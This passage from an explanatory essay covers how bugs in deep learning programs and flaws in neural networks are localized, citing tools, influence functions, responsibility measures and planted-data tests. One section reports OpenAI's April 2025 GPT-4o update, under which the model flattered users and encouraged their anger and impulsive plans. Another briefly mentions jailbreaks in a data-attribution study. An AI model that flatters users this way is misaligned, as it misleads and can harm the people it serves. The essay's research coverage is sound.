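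When DeepLocalize gets the location wrong, it is often because the symptom appears in a different place from the cause. In one program, the developer had chosen the wrong loss function and the wrong optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), and the tool reported a problem with the weights in layer 1. In another, the learning rate was 0.1 instead of 0.001, and the tool reported an error in the output of layer 2. The harmless "no discount" line in the ticket program ranked first for much the same reason.

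Another approach is to check the program against fixed rules without training anything. *Automatic Fault Detection for Deep Learning Programs Using Graph Transformations* (Nikanjam, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2021) describes NeuraLint, a tool that turns the program into a graph and searches it for 23 patterns that indicate a mistake or a poor design. The graph's nodes stand for the layers, the loss function, the optimizer and the data. In a program that distinguishes oranges from apples, for example, the last layer used softmax, which converts logits into probabilities that add up to 1, but the loss function didn't suit softmax. Another rule forbids giving all the weights in a layer the same starting value, because nothing would then make the neurons become different from one another.

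UMLAUT, an earlier tool, combines the two approaches. It makes ten checks, some on the program and some during training, and turns the results into advice. On the "exclusive or" program, it correctly warned about the learning rate but also reported that the last layer lacked softmax. That layer has a single output, for which softmax always gives 1, so following the advice would have made the network give the same answer for every input.

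Cao and colleagues wanted to avoid fixed rules and thresholds, so their tool, DeepFD (which is different from DeepFault), learns from training runs that they broke on purpose. They inserted up to five types of fault into copies of each of 233 working programs: a wrong loss function, optimizer, learning rate, number of epochs or activation function (the rule a neuron applies to its total, such as replacing negative numbers with zero). They counted a fault only if it significantly lowered the network's accuracy over repeated training runs.

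For each run, DeepFD records 20 quantities, such as the loss and how often it rose, and summarizes each in eight ways, such as its average and variance. Three simple classifiers learn to predict the inserted faults from these 160 numbers. Given a new program, DeepFD reports every type of fault that any of the three predicts, then finds the lines that set the corresponding values. If the program never sets a learning rate and relies on the default, DeepFD points to the line that chooses the optimizer. It can therefore report one kind of missing code, which coverage formulas can't rank.

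On the "exclusive or" program, DeepFD flagged all three faults and also the activation functions, and the repaired network reached 100% accuracy. On 58 real faulty programs, it correctly identified at least one type of fault in 52% and located a faulty line in 42%. The best results among three earlier tools were 27% and 23%.

### How the tools did in an independent test

Each of these results comes from the tool's own developers. In December 2024, Humbatova, Kim and colleagues compared DeepFD, NeuraLint, UMLAUT and DeepDiagnosis on 22 faulty programs in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*. DeepDiagnosis is a successor to DeepLocalize, whose messages are too vague to match to a particular fault. Nine of the faults were real and came from DeepFD's collection of 58, most of which had failed an earlier check of whether the reported fault and its fix could be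 reproduced. The other 13 were single faults that a mutation tool had inserted into working programs for classifying digits, small photos and news reports.

They scored the tools on recall and precision.

Recall = correct fault types named / all fault types in the known fix

Precision = correct fault types named / all fault types named

The table gives averages over the 22 programs. The last two columns also accept alternative fixes, which are explained below.

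| Tool | Recall, known fix only | Precision, known fix only | Recall, with alternatives | Precision, with alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| NeuraLint | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The best recall against the known fix was 0.31 and the best precision was 0.23, but no tool achieved both. NeuraLint's recall on the nine real faults was only 0.08, although its developers had reported a recall of 70.5% and a precision of 100% on programs they had collected themselves. UMLAUT recommended softmax for the last layer in 20 of the 22 programs, and in 73% of those cases the layer already had it. Humbatova and colleagues left such suggestions out, and the scores would have been lower if they had counted them.

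DeepFD's lead is also less impressive than it looks. It can report only five types of fault, and for the inserted faults it usually reported three or four of them. Picking the same number of types at random for each program would give an average recall of about 0.37, higher than DeepFD's 0.31. Nine of the 13 inserted faults were of a type DeepFD can report. It reported the right type for four of those nine, while random picking would get five or six. This is surprising because Cao and colleagues had trained DeepFD on faults inserted into programs for the same three datasets.

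### Counting other fixes that work

A tool might name a setting that isn't in the known fix, even though changing it would also have repaired the program. Humbatova and colleagues used neutrality analysis to look for such cases. In ordinary programs, a change is neutral if the program behaves the same on its tests. For a training program, they count a change as neutral if the resulting network is at least as accurate as before.

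The search starts from the faulty program and tries each change on a list, one at a time, such as doubling the number of epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten, swapping the loss function or deleting a layer. It trains each changed program ten times and averages the accuracy. It keeps the programs that are at least as accurate as the program they were made from, continues from the best five, and stops after 48 hours. Any program at least as accurate as the known fix counts as an alternative fix.

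Humbatova and colleagues found an average of 69 fixes for each inserted fault and 28 for each real one. They then scored each tool's recall against whichever fix best matched its answer. DeepFD's recall rose to 0.61. They report its new precision as 0.41, although their results for the individual programs average 0.37.

The old scores were too strict, but the new ones are probably too generous. A longer list of accepted answers would raise even a random guesser's recall. The search also doesn't check that every change in an alternative fix is needed. Suppose a new activation function repairs a network, and changing the batch size (the number of examples used in each training step) makes no difference. A program with both changes is as accurate as the known fix, so both settings become part of an accepted fix. A tool that names only the batch size then gets a recall of 0.5 for naming a harmless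 setting. Defects4J avoids this by accepting only minimal fixes.

For four of the 22 faults, the search found no alternative to the known fix. One of the four was in a real program from Stack Overflow, and its known fix included correcting the preprocessing, the steps that prepare the data before training. A later study of the same program suggests why the search found no other fix.

### Asking a language model

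In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), Kim, Humbatova and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the text of each faulty program with a short description of its task, and asked what might be wrong. Its average recall was 0.84 and its precision 0.39 against the known fixes, rising to 0.91 and 0.46 when alternative fixes were also counted. For the 13 programs with inserted faults, it named the fault in all ten repetitions. Its recall was lower on the real faults, at 0.62 against the known fixes and 0.79 with the alternatives.

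This is well above chance, since GPT-4 typically named no more than five of the 16 types of fault in the study. But a developer would still have to work through six or seven suggestions, many too general to point to a particular fault. Kim and colleagues think GPT-4 did well because the faults are common mistakes in choosing settings, which it can recognize without working out what the program does. They also describe most of the real examples as rather simple. Those examples came from public Stack Overflow posts, so GPT-4 may have seen some of the answers in its training data. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models would presumably do better.

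Without running the training programs, GPT-4 did better than tools that had recorded the loss and gradients in detail. This suggests that many of these faults are visible in the program's text to anyone who knows the usual practice. Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024) found something similar in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* with FL4Deep, a tool that covers a network's data and deployment as well as its training. Static information, which can be gathered without running anything, contributed most to the tool's performance.

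Kim and colleagues also compared ways of repairing the programs by changing their settings. Random search, with 20 times the original training time, significantly improved 17 of 30 networks and did about as well as two specialized optimization methods. If random changes to the settings often help, a poor result can't have depended on one setting alone. But in the program with the preprocessing fault, none of the methods could change the preprocessing, and none raised the network's average accuracy above 13%, while the known fix reached 99%. That fault had a definite location, and changes elsewhere couldn't make up for it.

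### When the program is correct and the examples are not

All of these tools would probably miss the camel network's flaw. Because the training photos contain no counterexamples, the loss falls as it should and the accuracy is high, and the settings can all be ordinary. Wardat and colleagues list problems with the distribution of the training data among those that DeepLocalize doesn't target. Finding a fault of this kind requires looking at the training examples.

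Influence functions estimate how leaving out one training example would have changed the network's loss on a chosen test example. Koh and Liang (2017) took the idea from statistics and applied it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The estimate is

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × g_test · H⁻¹ g_train

Here n is the number of training examples, and g_test and g_train are the gradients of the loss on the test example and the training example. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. H, the Hessian, is a table of how fast the gradient of the average training loss changes as each weight changes, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

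The formula assumes that the gradients of all the examples cancel out at the end of training, so the weights stop moving. Removing one example upsets this balance by g_train / n, and the weights have to move by H⁻¹ g_train / n to restore it. Multiplying this movement by g_test gives its approximate effect on the test loss.

Suppose a model's only weight, w, is its prediction for the price of a ticket. The training prices are $10, $10, $10 and $50, and the last is a typing error. With a loss of (w − price)² / 2, training sets w to the average, 20. For a test ticket that costs $10, the loss is 50 and the gradient is 20 − 10 = 10. The gradient for the $50 example is 20 − 50 = −30, and H is 1.

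| Example removed | Estimated change in test loss | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The $50 ticket | ¼ × 10 × (−30) = −75 | −50 |
| One of the $10 tickets | ¼ × 10 × 10 = +25 | +39 |

The estimates correctly pick out the typing error, but their sizes are wrong. The first is impossible, because the test loss started at only 50 and can't fall below zero. The formula assumes that the loss keeps changing at the rate it has at the current weights, which is only true for very small changes.

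Large networks need further approximations. Engineers usually stop training before the gradients cancel out completely, and many sets of weights may work equally well, so retraining could produce a different set. For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion rows and a billion columns, which is too large to store or invert, so researchers replace it with something much simpler. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) did this for language models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. Adding up the estimates for single examples can also be misleading when many examples cause a flaw together, since removing any one of them may change almost nothing.

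One test is to remove the examples that a method identifies as the cause of a flaw, retrain the model, and see whether the flaw disappears. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, using examples they had traced from harmful outputs. They studied gender bias and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), and the retrained models were safer. The result supports the view for flaws that come from bad examples, though a safer model can still have some of the flaw. It also matters whether attribution finds examples that a simpler method, such as a filter for harmful text, would miss.

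Removing examples wouldn't help the camel network. Each photo of a camel on sand has the right label, and without those photos the network would have no camels to learn from. The fault is that the training data has no camels on grass and no cows on beaches. This is similar to missing code in a program, and influence functions can't locate it because they rank only examples that are in the training set.

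### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Deployed models go through several kinds of training at once, which makes it harder to trace a fault to one cause. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, in May.

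OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial when it examined them separately. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give to ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably made matters worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. It also said that memory sometimes increased sycophancy, but that it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

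This supports the view that the fault was in training, but it doesn't locate the fault in a single part of training. The new reward looks most like a faulty line, yet on OpenAI's account it did its damage partly by outweighing the main reward, which was working properly. Giving the new reward less weight might have prevented the problem, and so might strengthening the main one. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its repair couldn't show which change was responsible because returning to the previous version of the model undid all the changes together.

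## The view that a location exists only relative to a repair

Engineers who had prevented GPT-4o's sycophancy by giving the new reward less weight would probably say the fault was in that reward, while engineers who had instead strengthened the main reward would say the main reward had been too weak. Some people conclude that a flaw has no location until someone chooses a repair. On this view, "the flaw is at X" means "changing X removes the flaw and little else".

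Whether that longer sentence is true depends on which changes are allowed and which behavior must stay the same. Each repair to the camel network, including the one Arachne would make, changes a different weight, and that weight is a correct location for the fault given the changes the repair allows.

### Ten neurons and 210 repairs

Suppose a larger network has ten neurons that respond to sand. On a photo of a cow on a beach, each of them adds 0.3 to a score, for a total of 3.0. The network answers "camel" whenever the score is above 2.0, so it gets this photo wrong. Removing three of the neurons leaves a score of 2.1, which is still too high. Removing four leaves 1.8, and the network answers correctly. Any four will do, and there are 210 ways to choose four neurons from ten. This photo gives no reason to prefer one of these repairs, because they all produce the same score.

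Allowing other kinds of change gives other answers.

| Allowed change | Smallest repair | Number of such repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove neurons | Remove four neurons | 210 |
| Give any neuron's contribution a new value | Change one neuron's contribution from 0.3 to −0.7 | 10 |
| Change all contributions, keeping the sum of the squared changes as small as possible | Lower all ten from 0.3 to 0.2 | 1 |
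| Raise the threshold | Raise it from 2.0 to 3.0 | 1 |

So the flaw is in four neurons, one, all ten or none, depending on what the person making the repair is willing to change.

The location depends just as much on which behavior the repair must preserve. Suppose that a hump adds 2.5 to the score. A camel in a meadow then scores 2.5, which is enough for the right answer with a threshold of 2.0 but not with 3.0. A repair that must preserve the right answer for camels in meadows therefore cannot raise the threshold to 3.0. The network may also use the ten neurons for other tasks. If it needs five of them for those tasks, only five of the 210 repairs remain. If it needs six, one repair remains, and the flaw seems to have a precise location in the other four neurons, although the cow's score is the same as before. If it needs seven, no repair by removal is possible.

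### Degrees of responsibility

Giving every neuron a share of the blame can avoid the choice among the 210 repairs. Gradient attribution multiplies each neuron's activation by the rate at which the score changes with that activation. Here each neuron gets 0.3 out of 3.0, or a tenth. This is a fair description of where the score comes from, but it ignores the threshold, so it can't show how many neurons someone would have to remove.

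Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that does depend on the threshold. They start from elections. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made the difference, yet the votes together did. They define the degree of responsibility of a cause for an outcome as

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch changed the winner, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, and N is 0, so each of those voters has a responsibility of 1. Anything that isn't a cause at all gets 0.

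For one of the ten neurons, the calculation goes as follows.

| Other neurons removed | Score with this neuron | Score without it | Does the answer depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | no |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.4 | no |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.1 | no |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.8 | yes |

N is 3, so each neuron's degree of responsibility is 1 / (3 + 1) = 1/4. The definition also requires that the other three changes alone not alter the outcome, and they don't, since a score of 2.1 still gives "camel". The ten degrees add up to 2.5 rather than 1, so they are not shares of a whole.

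Each neuron would have a responsibility of 1 with a threshold of 2.8, because removing any one would be enough, and 1/10 with a threshold of 0.2, because all ten would have to be removed. Gradient attribution gives each neuron 1/10 in every case.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of how people explain things, describes responsibility as a measure of the "degree of necessity" of causes. It reports experiments in which Chockler and Halpern's model was better than two simpler models at predicting how people assign responsibility to members of a group. Engineers can use the measure to check how well a system tolerates faults, because a low degree means that the outcome survives the loss of several parts. When the outcome is a flaw, this makes it harder to remove, as with the sand flaw, which survives the removal of any three neurons.

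The measure still depends on which changes are allowed. Chockler and Halpern show this with an example in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If one may imagine that Billy throws and misses, whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy alone, and her responsibility is 1. If Billy never misses, one has to imagine that he doesn't throw. That is one change, so her responsibility is 1/2. Billy's is 0 either way, because his rock never hit the bottle. Suzy's degree of responsibility therefore depends on the allowed changes, but the fact that her rock broke the bottle and Billy's didn't does not. Something similar may be true of networks, where there is a fact about what happened during a particular run even if there is none about which repair is best.

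### Five meanings of location

People use "where the flaw is" to mean at least five things, each with its own test. The table applies each test to the beach cow example.

| Meaning | Test | Result for the ten neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Active when the failure occurs | Compare activations on failing and passing inputs | All ten |
| Necessary for the failure | Remove the part and see whether the failure stops | No single neuron, but any group of four |
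| Sufficient for the failure | Remove the other neurons and see whether the failure remains | Any group of seven |
| Where the information is stored | Try to read the information from that part alone | Each neuron by itself |
| Where a small change repairs it | Try the allowed changes and keep the smallest one that works | Four neurons, one, all ten, or the threshold |

Any seven neurons are sufficient because they add up to 2.1. Whether the photo contains sand can be read from any one neuron, so by the storage test the network holds ten copies of the information, yet removing any one copy changes nothing. The threshold carries no information about the photo, but raising it repairs the failure.

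Richard Wright's NESS test, used in law, counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with Halpern's own definition of a cause. All ten neurons pass the test, because each belongs to groups of seven that would no longer produce "camel" without it. This seems right as an account of what caused the answer, but it is little help to someone looking for a place to intervene, because it leaves all ten neurons as candidates.

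Many disagreements between localization methods may come from applying different tests. DeepFault ranks neurons by when they are active. Wang and colleagues tested for something close to sufficiency by steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona direction, and for something close to necessity by steering misaligned models away from it. Arachne searches for weights where a change repairs the output. There is no reason to expect these methods to agree, even if they all work perfectly.

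The different meanings of a flaw's "location" sometimes pick out the same place. If a prompt fails because of an undertrained token, the token's row in the embedding table is active in the failure, and replacing the row with a well-trained one would probably fix it. Filtering the token out of every prompt is another possible repair, but few people would then say that the flaw was in the filter. A flaw has a location in a fairly strong sense when every reasonable test points to the same place.

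### When the rest of the model makes up for a missing part

Unlike the ten made-up neurons, parts of real language models react when someone removes another part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the rest of the model respond.

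For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removal also cuts off any information that later layers use from that layer. After McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more than it had before. Some late layers of neurons, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these responses together restored about 70% of what the removal had taken away. The model compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches parts off during training. Others had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout.

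Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation for single attention heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

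Part of this compensation, possibly 30%, needs no backup. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If the right token's logit is 15, a 2% increase in scale adds back 0.3, which would account for the whole gap in the example. How much the stream shrinks depends partly on what replaces the head's output. For one head in the last attention layer, replacing its output with zeros sometimes raised the right token's logit, although the head had been supporting that token. The result of removing a head therefore depends on which replacement is chosen.

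McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible part is the layer that produces the output in the intact model or the parts that take over when that layer is removed. They suggest using Halpern's theory of causation to answer this. The problem closely resembles a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so if hers had missed. The original layer is like Suzy's rock, and the parts that take over are like Billy's. The original layer better explains the output, but someone who wants to stop the output has to deal with both.

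Layers also respond to one another in an intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, neighboring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, so on average each layer partly reversed what the previous one had added. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

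Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's contribution up and down to test whether the next layer was reacting to it. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often pushed in the direction of the missing contribution, especially early in the model. They caution that such conditions never occur in normal use and that this compensation may have a separate cause. The correction was also selective, with the next layer almost completely reversing some directions and strengthening others.

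A direction that looks suspicious in one layer's output may be gone after the next layer, and that next layer might partly undo a small repair. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering often needs large pushes, though they haven't tested it.

These experiments are good evidence that activity, necessity and contribution can differ in real models. They are weaker evidence about flaws, because they measure ordinary predictions. Compensation is also incomplete. If the rest of the model restores 70% of the loss caused by removing a part, the other 30% is still measurable, so the test only underestimates the part's importance.

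### Many explanations of one small network

Even a complete search of a network may not settle where it performs a computation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or". The network was small enough for them to test every circuit by deleting neurons and connections in every possible combination. They found 85 circuits that still gave the right answers on their own.

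They then tried to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates. "Exclusive or" can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both", or as "only the first is 1, or only the second is". The middle neurons would stand for different things in the two cases. On average, about 536 interpretations fitted each circuit's activations.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for "exclusive or" and searching for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied activations from one run into another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. The test is demanding because it uses interventions and not just correlations, but the results still could not show which algorithm the network used or where.

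The count of 85 circuits is probably less alarming than it sounds, because a circuit did not have to be minimal, and one with an unnecessary extra connection could count separately. In the ten-neuron example, each of the 120 groups of seven is enough to produce "camel", and counting larger groups as well raises the total to 176. Counting non-minimal circuits doesn't explain the matches with two different algorithms, though.

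As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, presumably because fewer neurons were available for each gate. A large language model has far more neurons but also more tasks to handle, and nobody knows which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues also examined one larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

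In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected only because it needs one more neuron than a completely different one. They consider the practical reply that explanations needn't be unique if they predict a network's behavior and help people control it. For an engineer, that is reasonable as long as the competing explanations lead to repairs that work equally well. Having several explanations becomes a problem when two repairs give the same results on every test but differ on an untested input.

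### Whether programs are different

A bug in a program can also have several correct repairs. The bug in `find` had four correct patches, and the search for neutral changes to training programs found dozens of fixes for a typical fault. If a location existed only relative to a repair, programmers who repaired a bug differently should have disagreed about where it was.

In the experiment by Böhme and colleagues, an average of about 85% of the participants gave essentially the same explanation of a bug. Those who gave a different one rated their confidence in it at 2.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.7 for the others. Yet each bug had an average of 1.9 correct fixes based on different ideas, and 31% of the submitted patches changed none of the statements in the agreed explanation. The participants could evidently say where a bug was without first deciding how to fix it.

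This is the best evidence against applying the view to programs, but it doesn't show that each bug had a single location. Böhme and colleagues asked participants for three to five regions of code needed to explain each bug. A typical explanation mentioned about ten statements, often in different functions or files. Agreement fell quickly after the most popular location. Typically, between half and two-thirds of the participants named the second most popular location, and between a third and half named the third. They agreed on a brief account of how the bug arose that involved several places in the code.

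Much of this agreement comes from knowing what the program is meant to do. The ticket program would pass its tests if someone changed "greater than 65" to "greater than 64", or added a line giving the discount to anyone who is exactly 65. Programmers would still call the comparison the fault, because the theater's rule is "65 and over" and the comparison is where the program applies that rule. Code reviewers use the same knowledge when they reject a patch that makes the test pass without fixing the cause. Böhme and colleagues rejected 19 patches for treating the symptom, for example by deleting a check so that it could no longer fail.

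Readable structure also helps. For the bug in `find`, Ochiai gave 26 statements the same score of 0.98. The participants had identified one of them, the first call to the function that moves the pointer. The test results didn't distinguish this call from the other 25 statements, but people who read the code could see what the function was for and why calling it twice would go wrong.

The difference between programs and networks therefore seems to be one of degree. Suppose someone finds a program as bare machine instructions, with no names, documentation or record of its purpose. It fails a test, and several changes would make it pass. That person would be in much the same position as someone with a faulty network. Böhme and colleagues' participants had the source code, yet most doubted that a tool could fully diagnose or repair such bugs, partly because it would lack a complete specification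 of what the program should do.

### What would narrow the choice in a network

The most obvious substitute for a specification is to require that a repair preserve more behavior. In the ten-neuron example, requiring it to preserve behavior on other tasks could reduce the 210 repairs to one, or to none. Something close to the latter happened when engineers at Fujitsu required that their tool cause no new errors. If no repairs remained, the flaw would have no location for the kind of change they tried, although a different kind might still work.

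An earlier version of the model could provide another standard, as it did for NeuRecover. Halpern's review includes a refined definition of cause that accounts for what is normal, because people tend to blame whatever departed from the usual. If a model behaved well before fine-tuning, its earlier version provides a normal value for each weight. The question of which changes caused the misbehavior has far fewer possible answers than the question of which weights are wrong, though it may still have more than one. Comparing the two versions also doesn't help with a flaw that was there from the start.

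Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter rules, under which an explanation would have to account for all of the network's internal states, and anyone who left a part out would have to show that it made no difference. This would exclude many circuits that work only when tested in isolation, but it might also exclude every explanation short enough for a person to use.

People can also specify what a network should do even though they didn't write its weights. The three photos weren't enough to choose between the repairs to the camel network, but someone who adds that the background shouldn't matter can create new tests. One is a photo of a hornless calf on a beach, for which the only input is sand. If the repair raised the weight from horns to B or from B to the cow logit, the network still classifies the calf as a camel, with a camel logit of 4 and a cow logit of −2. If the repair set the weight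 from sand to A to 0, both logits are 0. The network still can't recognize the calf, but it no longer treats sand as evidence of a camel.

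## Do the methods find a flaw whose place is known in advance?

A new test photo can help someone choose between repairs, but it can't show whether a localization method picked the right neurons or weights. Checking that requires knowing in advance where the flaw is, and DeepFault's developers and most other researchers who ranked parts of networks did not know.

Checking one method's answers against another's is circular, as *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out, because both methods could pick the same wrong weights. A successful edit doesn't confirm the location either. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and Bansal, 2023) found that people can change a stored fact by editing weights far from where existing methods place it.

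The alternative is to put something into chosen weights and check whether a method finds it there. Software testers have done this to programs since the 1970s, under the name fault seeding. Someone adds known bugs without telling the testers where they are, and the share the testers find is used to estimate how many real bugs remain. If the testers find 80 of 100 seeded bugs and also 40 real ones, they have presumably found about 80% of the real ones too, so about ten real bugs remain. The estimate assumes that real bugs are as easy to find as seeded ones, and the results for artificial and real faults in Defects4J give reason to question that assumption.

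### Confining what a network learns to chosen weights

Seeding a bug in a program is easy because a person can type it in. Nobody knows which weight values would make a language model recite a certain phone number, so training has to set them, and training normally changes nearly every weight.

Gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) limits which parts of a network can learn from each training example. Each example comes with a mask, usually a list of zeros and ones. The network still uses all its weights to compute an answer, but when the training program works backward through the network to calculate the gradients, it multiplies them by the mask. A zero stops the corresponding part of the network from learning from that example.

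In the camel network, for example, someone could give every photo with sand a mask of 1 for neuron A and 0 for neuron B. The weights leading into B would then learn only from photos without sand. Any habit that the hidden layer picked up from sandy photos would have to be in the weights leading into A. (The weights from the two neurons to the logits could still learn from every photo, so the confinement would not be complete.)

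Cloud and colleagues tried this on a network that compresses an image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and redraws the digit from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16. To check the split, they trained a separate network to redraw every digit from the second 16 numbers alone. It redrew 5 to 9 well but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. An ordinary network of this kind doesn't separate the digits this way. Even when trained on only five of them, it can redraw the other five quite accurately.

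Routing can also put material in the chosen place that nobody routed there. In a language model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed the token "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. After training, that entry also matched the tokens for Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento. They call this effect absorption. It is useful to a developer who wants to confine a harmful ability but can label only some of the training examples that produce it. It complicates tests of localization methods, because the chosen place may hold more than the experimenter intended.

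### Sentences planted in chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, used a simpler planting method. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, after their models' training data had been collected. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of a model and randomly picked 1% of the neurons in its feed-forward layers. They then trained only the weights leading out of those neurons until the model had memorized the sentence.

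Chang and colleagues then tested whether five methods could find the neurons. "Activations" ranks each neuron by how active it is and how large its outgoing weights are. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the activations rise from zero to their actual values. Zero-out switches off one neuron at a time and measures how much worse the model recalls the sentence. Slimming and hard concrete, which they adapted from ways of shrinking networks, search all the neurons together for a small set that is enough for the model to recall the sentence.

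The table gives the percentage of the planted neurons that each method found when it selected 1% of the neurons. Because 1% of the neurons held the sentence, each figure is also the percentage of the method's selections that were right.

| Method | GPT-2, 124 million weights | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | Pythia, 2.8 billion | Pythia, 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concrete | 49.5 | 29.7 | 34.3 | 36.8 |
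| Slimming | 48.1 | 19.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
| Zero-out | 24.9 | 4.1 | 10.6 | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Activations | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The best methods did far better than chance, so localization methods can find something that has a specific location in a network. But most of the neurons they selected in the larger models were wrong. Zero-out did surprisingly badly for a method that tests every neuron, probably because many neurons jointly stored each sentence, so switching off one made little difference, as with the ten neurons that respond to sand.

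A more compact target was easier to find. When Chang and colleagues planted sentences in 0.1% of the neurons and had each method select 0.1%, hard concrete found 46% of the target neurons in the largest model, and even the simple activations method found 34%.

These conditions were favorable, though. Each copy learned only one sentence, so the trained weights may have stood out in a way that weights from ordinary training would not.

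Chang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on passages that the models had memorized during their original training, such as famous quotations and software licenses. Because these passages have no reference location, they checked whether switching off the neurons identified by a method made the model forget one passage and keep the rest. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons identified by hard concrete made the largest model forget 57.7% of the tokens in the target passage, but it also damaged the model's memory of other passages. This happened with every other method too.

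The five methods ranked in the same order in both tests, which is some reason to think that methods good at finding planted sentences are also good at finding passages memorized in ordinary training. But those passages don't seem to be as neatly located. They apparently shared neurons, whereas the experimenters had reserved separate neurons for each planted sentence.

### Personal data scattered over a whole model

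LACUNA is a larger test with a finer target. Boglioni and colleagues planted the personal details of invented people in two open language models, a 1-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 and a 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 3. The flaw is that the model gives out a person's phone number whenever a user asks for it.

They divided 1,200 profiles into six groups and gave each group its own random, non-overlapping 5% of the eligible weights. The embedding table, the last two blocks of layers and a few other weights were not eligible. When a training example concerned someone in the first group, a mask like those in gradient routing allowed only that group's weights to change. Ordinary text made up more than half of the training text and could change all the weights. This makes the planting more realistic than training on one sentence with the rest of the model frozen.

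A classifier that looked for the planted weights by statistical traces of the masked training did only slightly better than guessing. The experimenters could not make the target much smaller, because with 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorized enough of the data to be usable. Even with 5%, the models memorized less than when all the weights could learn.

Boglioni and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods, which try to make a trained model forget particular information without retraining it from scratch. The models had to forget the people in three groups and remember those in the other three. AlphaEdit changes feed-forward weights in a few layers where earlier research had located stored facts. MemFlex uses gradients to choose the parts of the network where the data to forget and the data to keep require different changes. SimNPO trains the model to give the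 unwanted answers a lower probability, without trying to locate anything.

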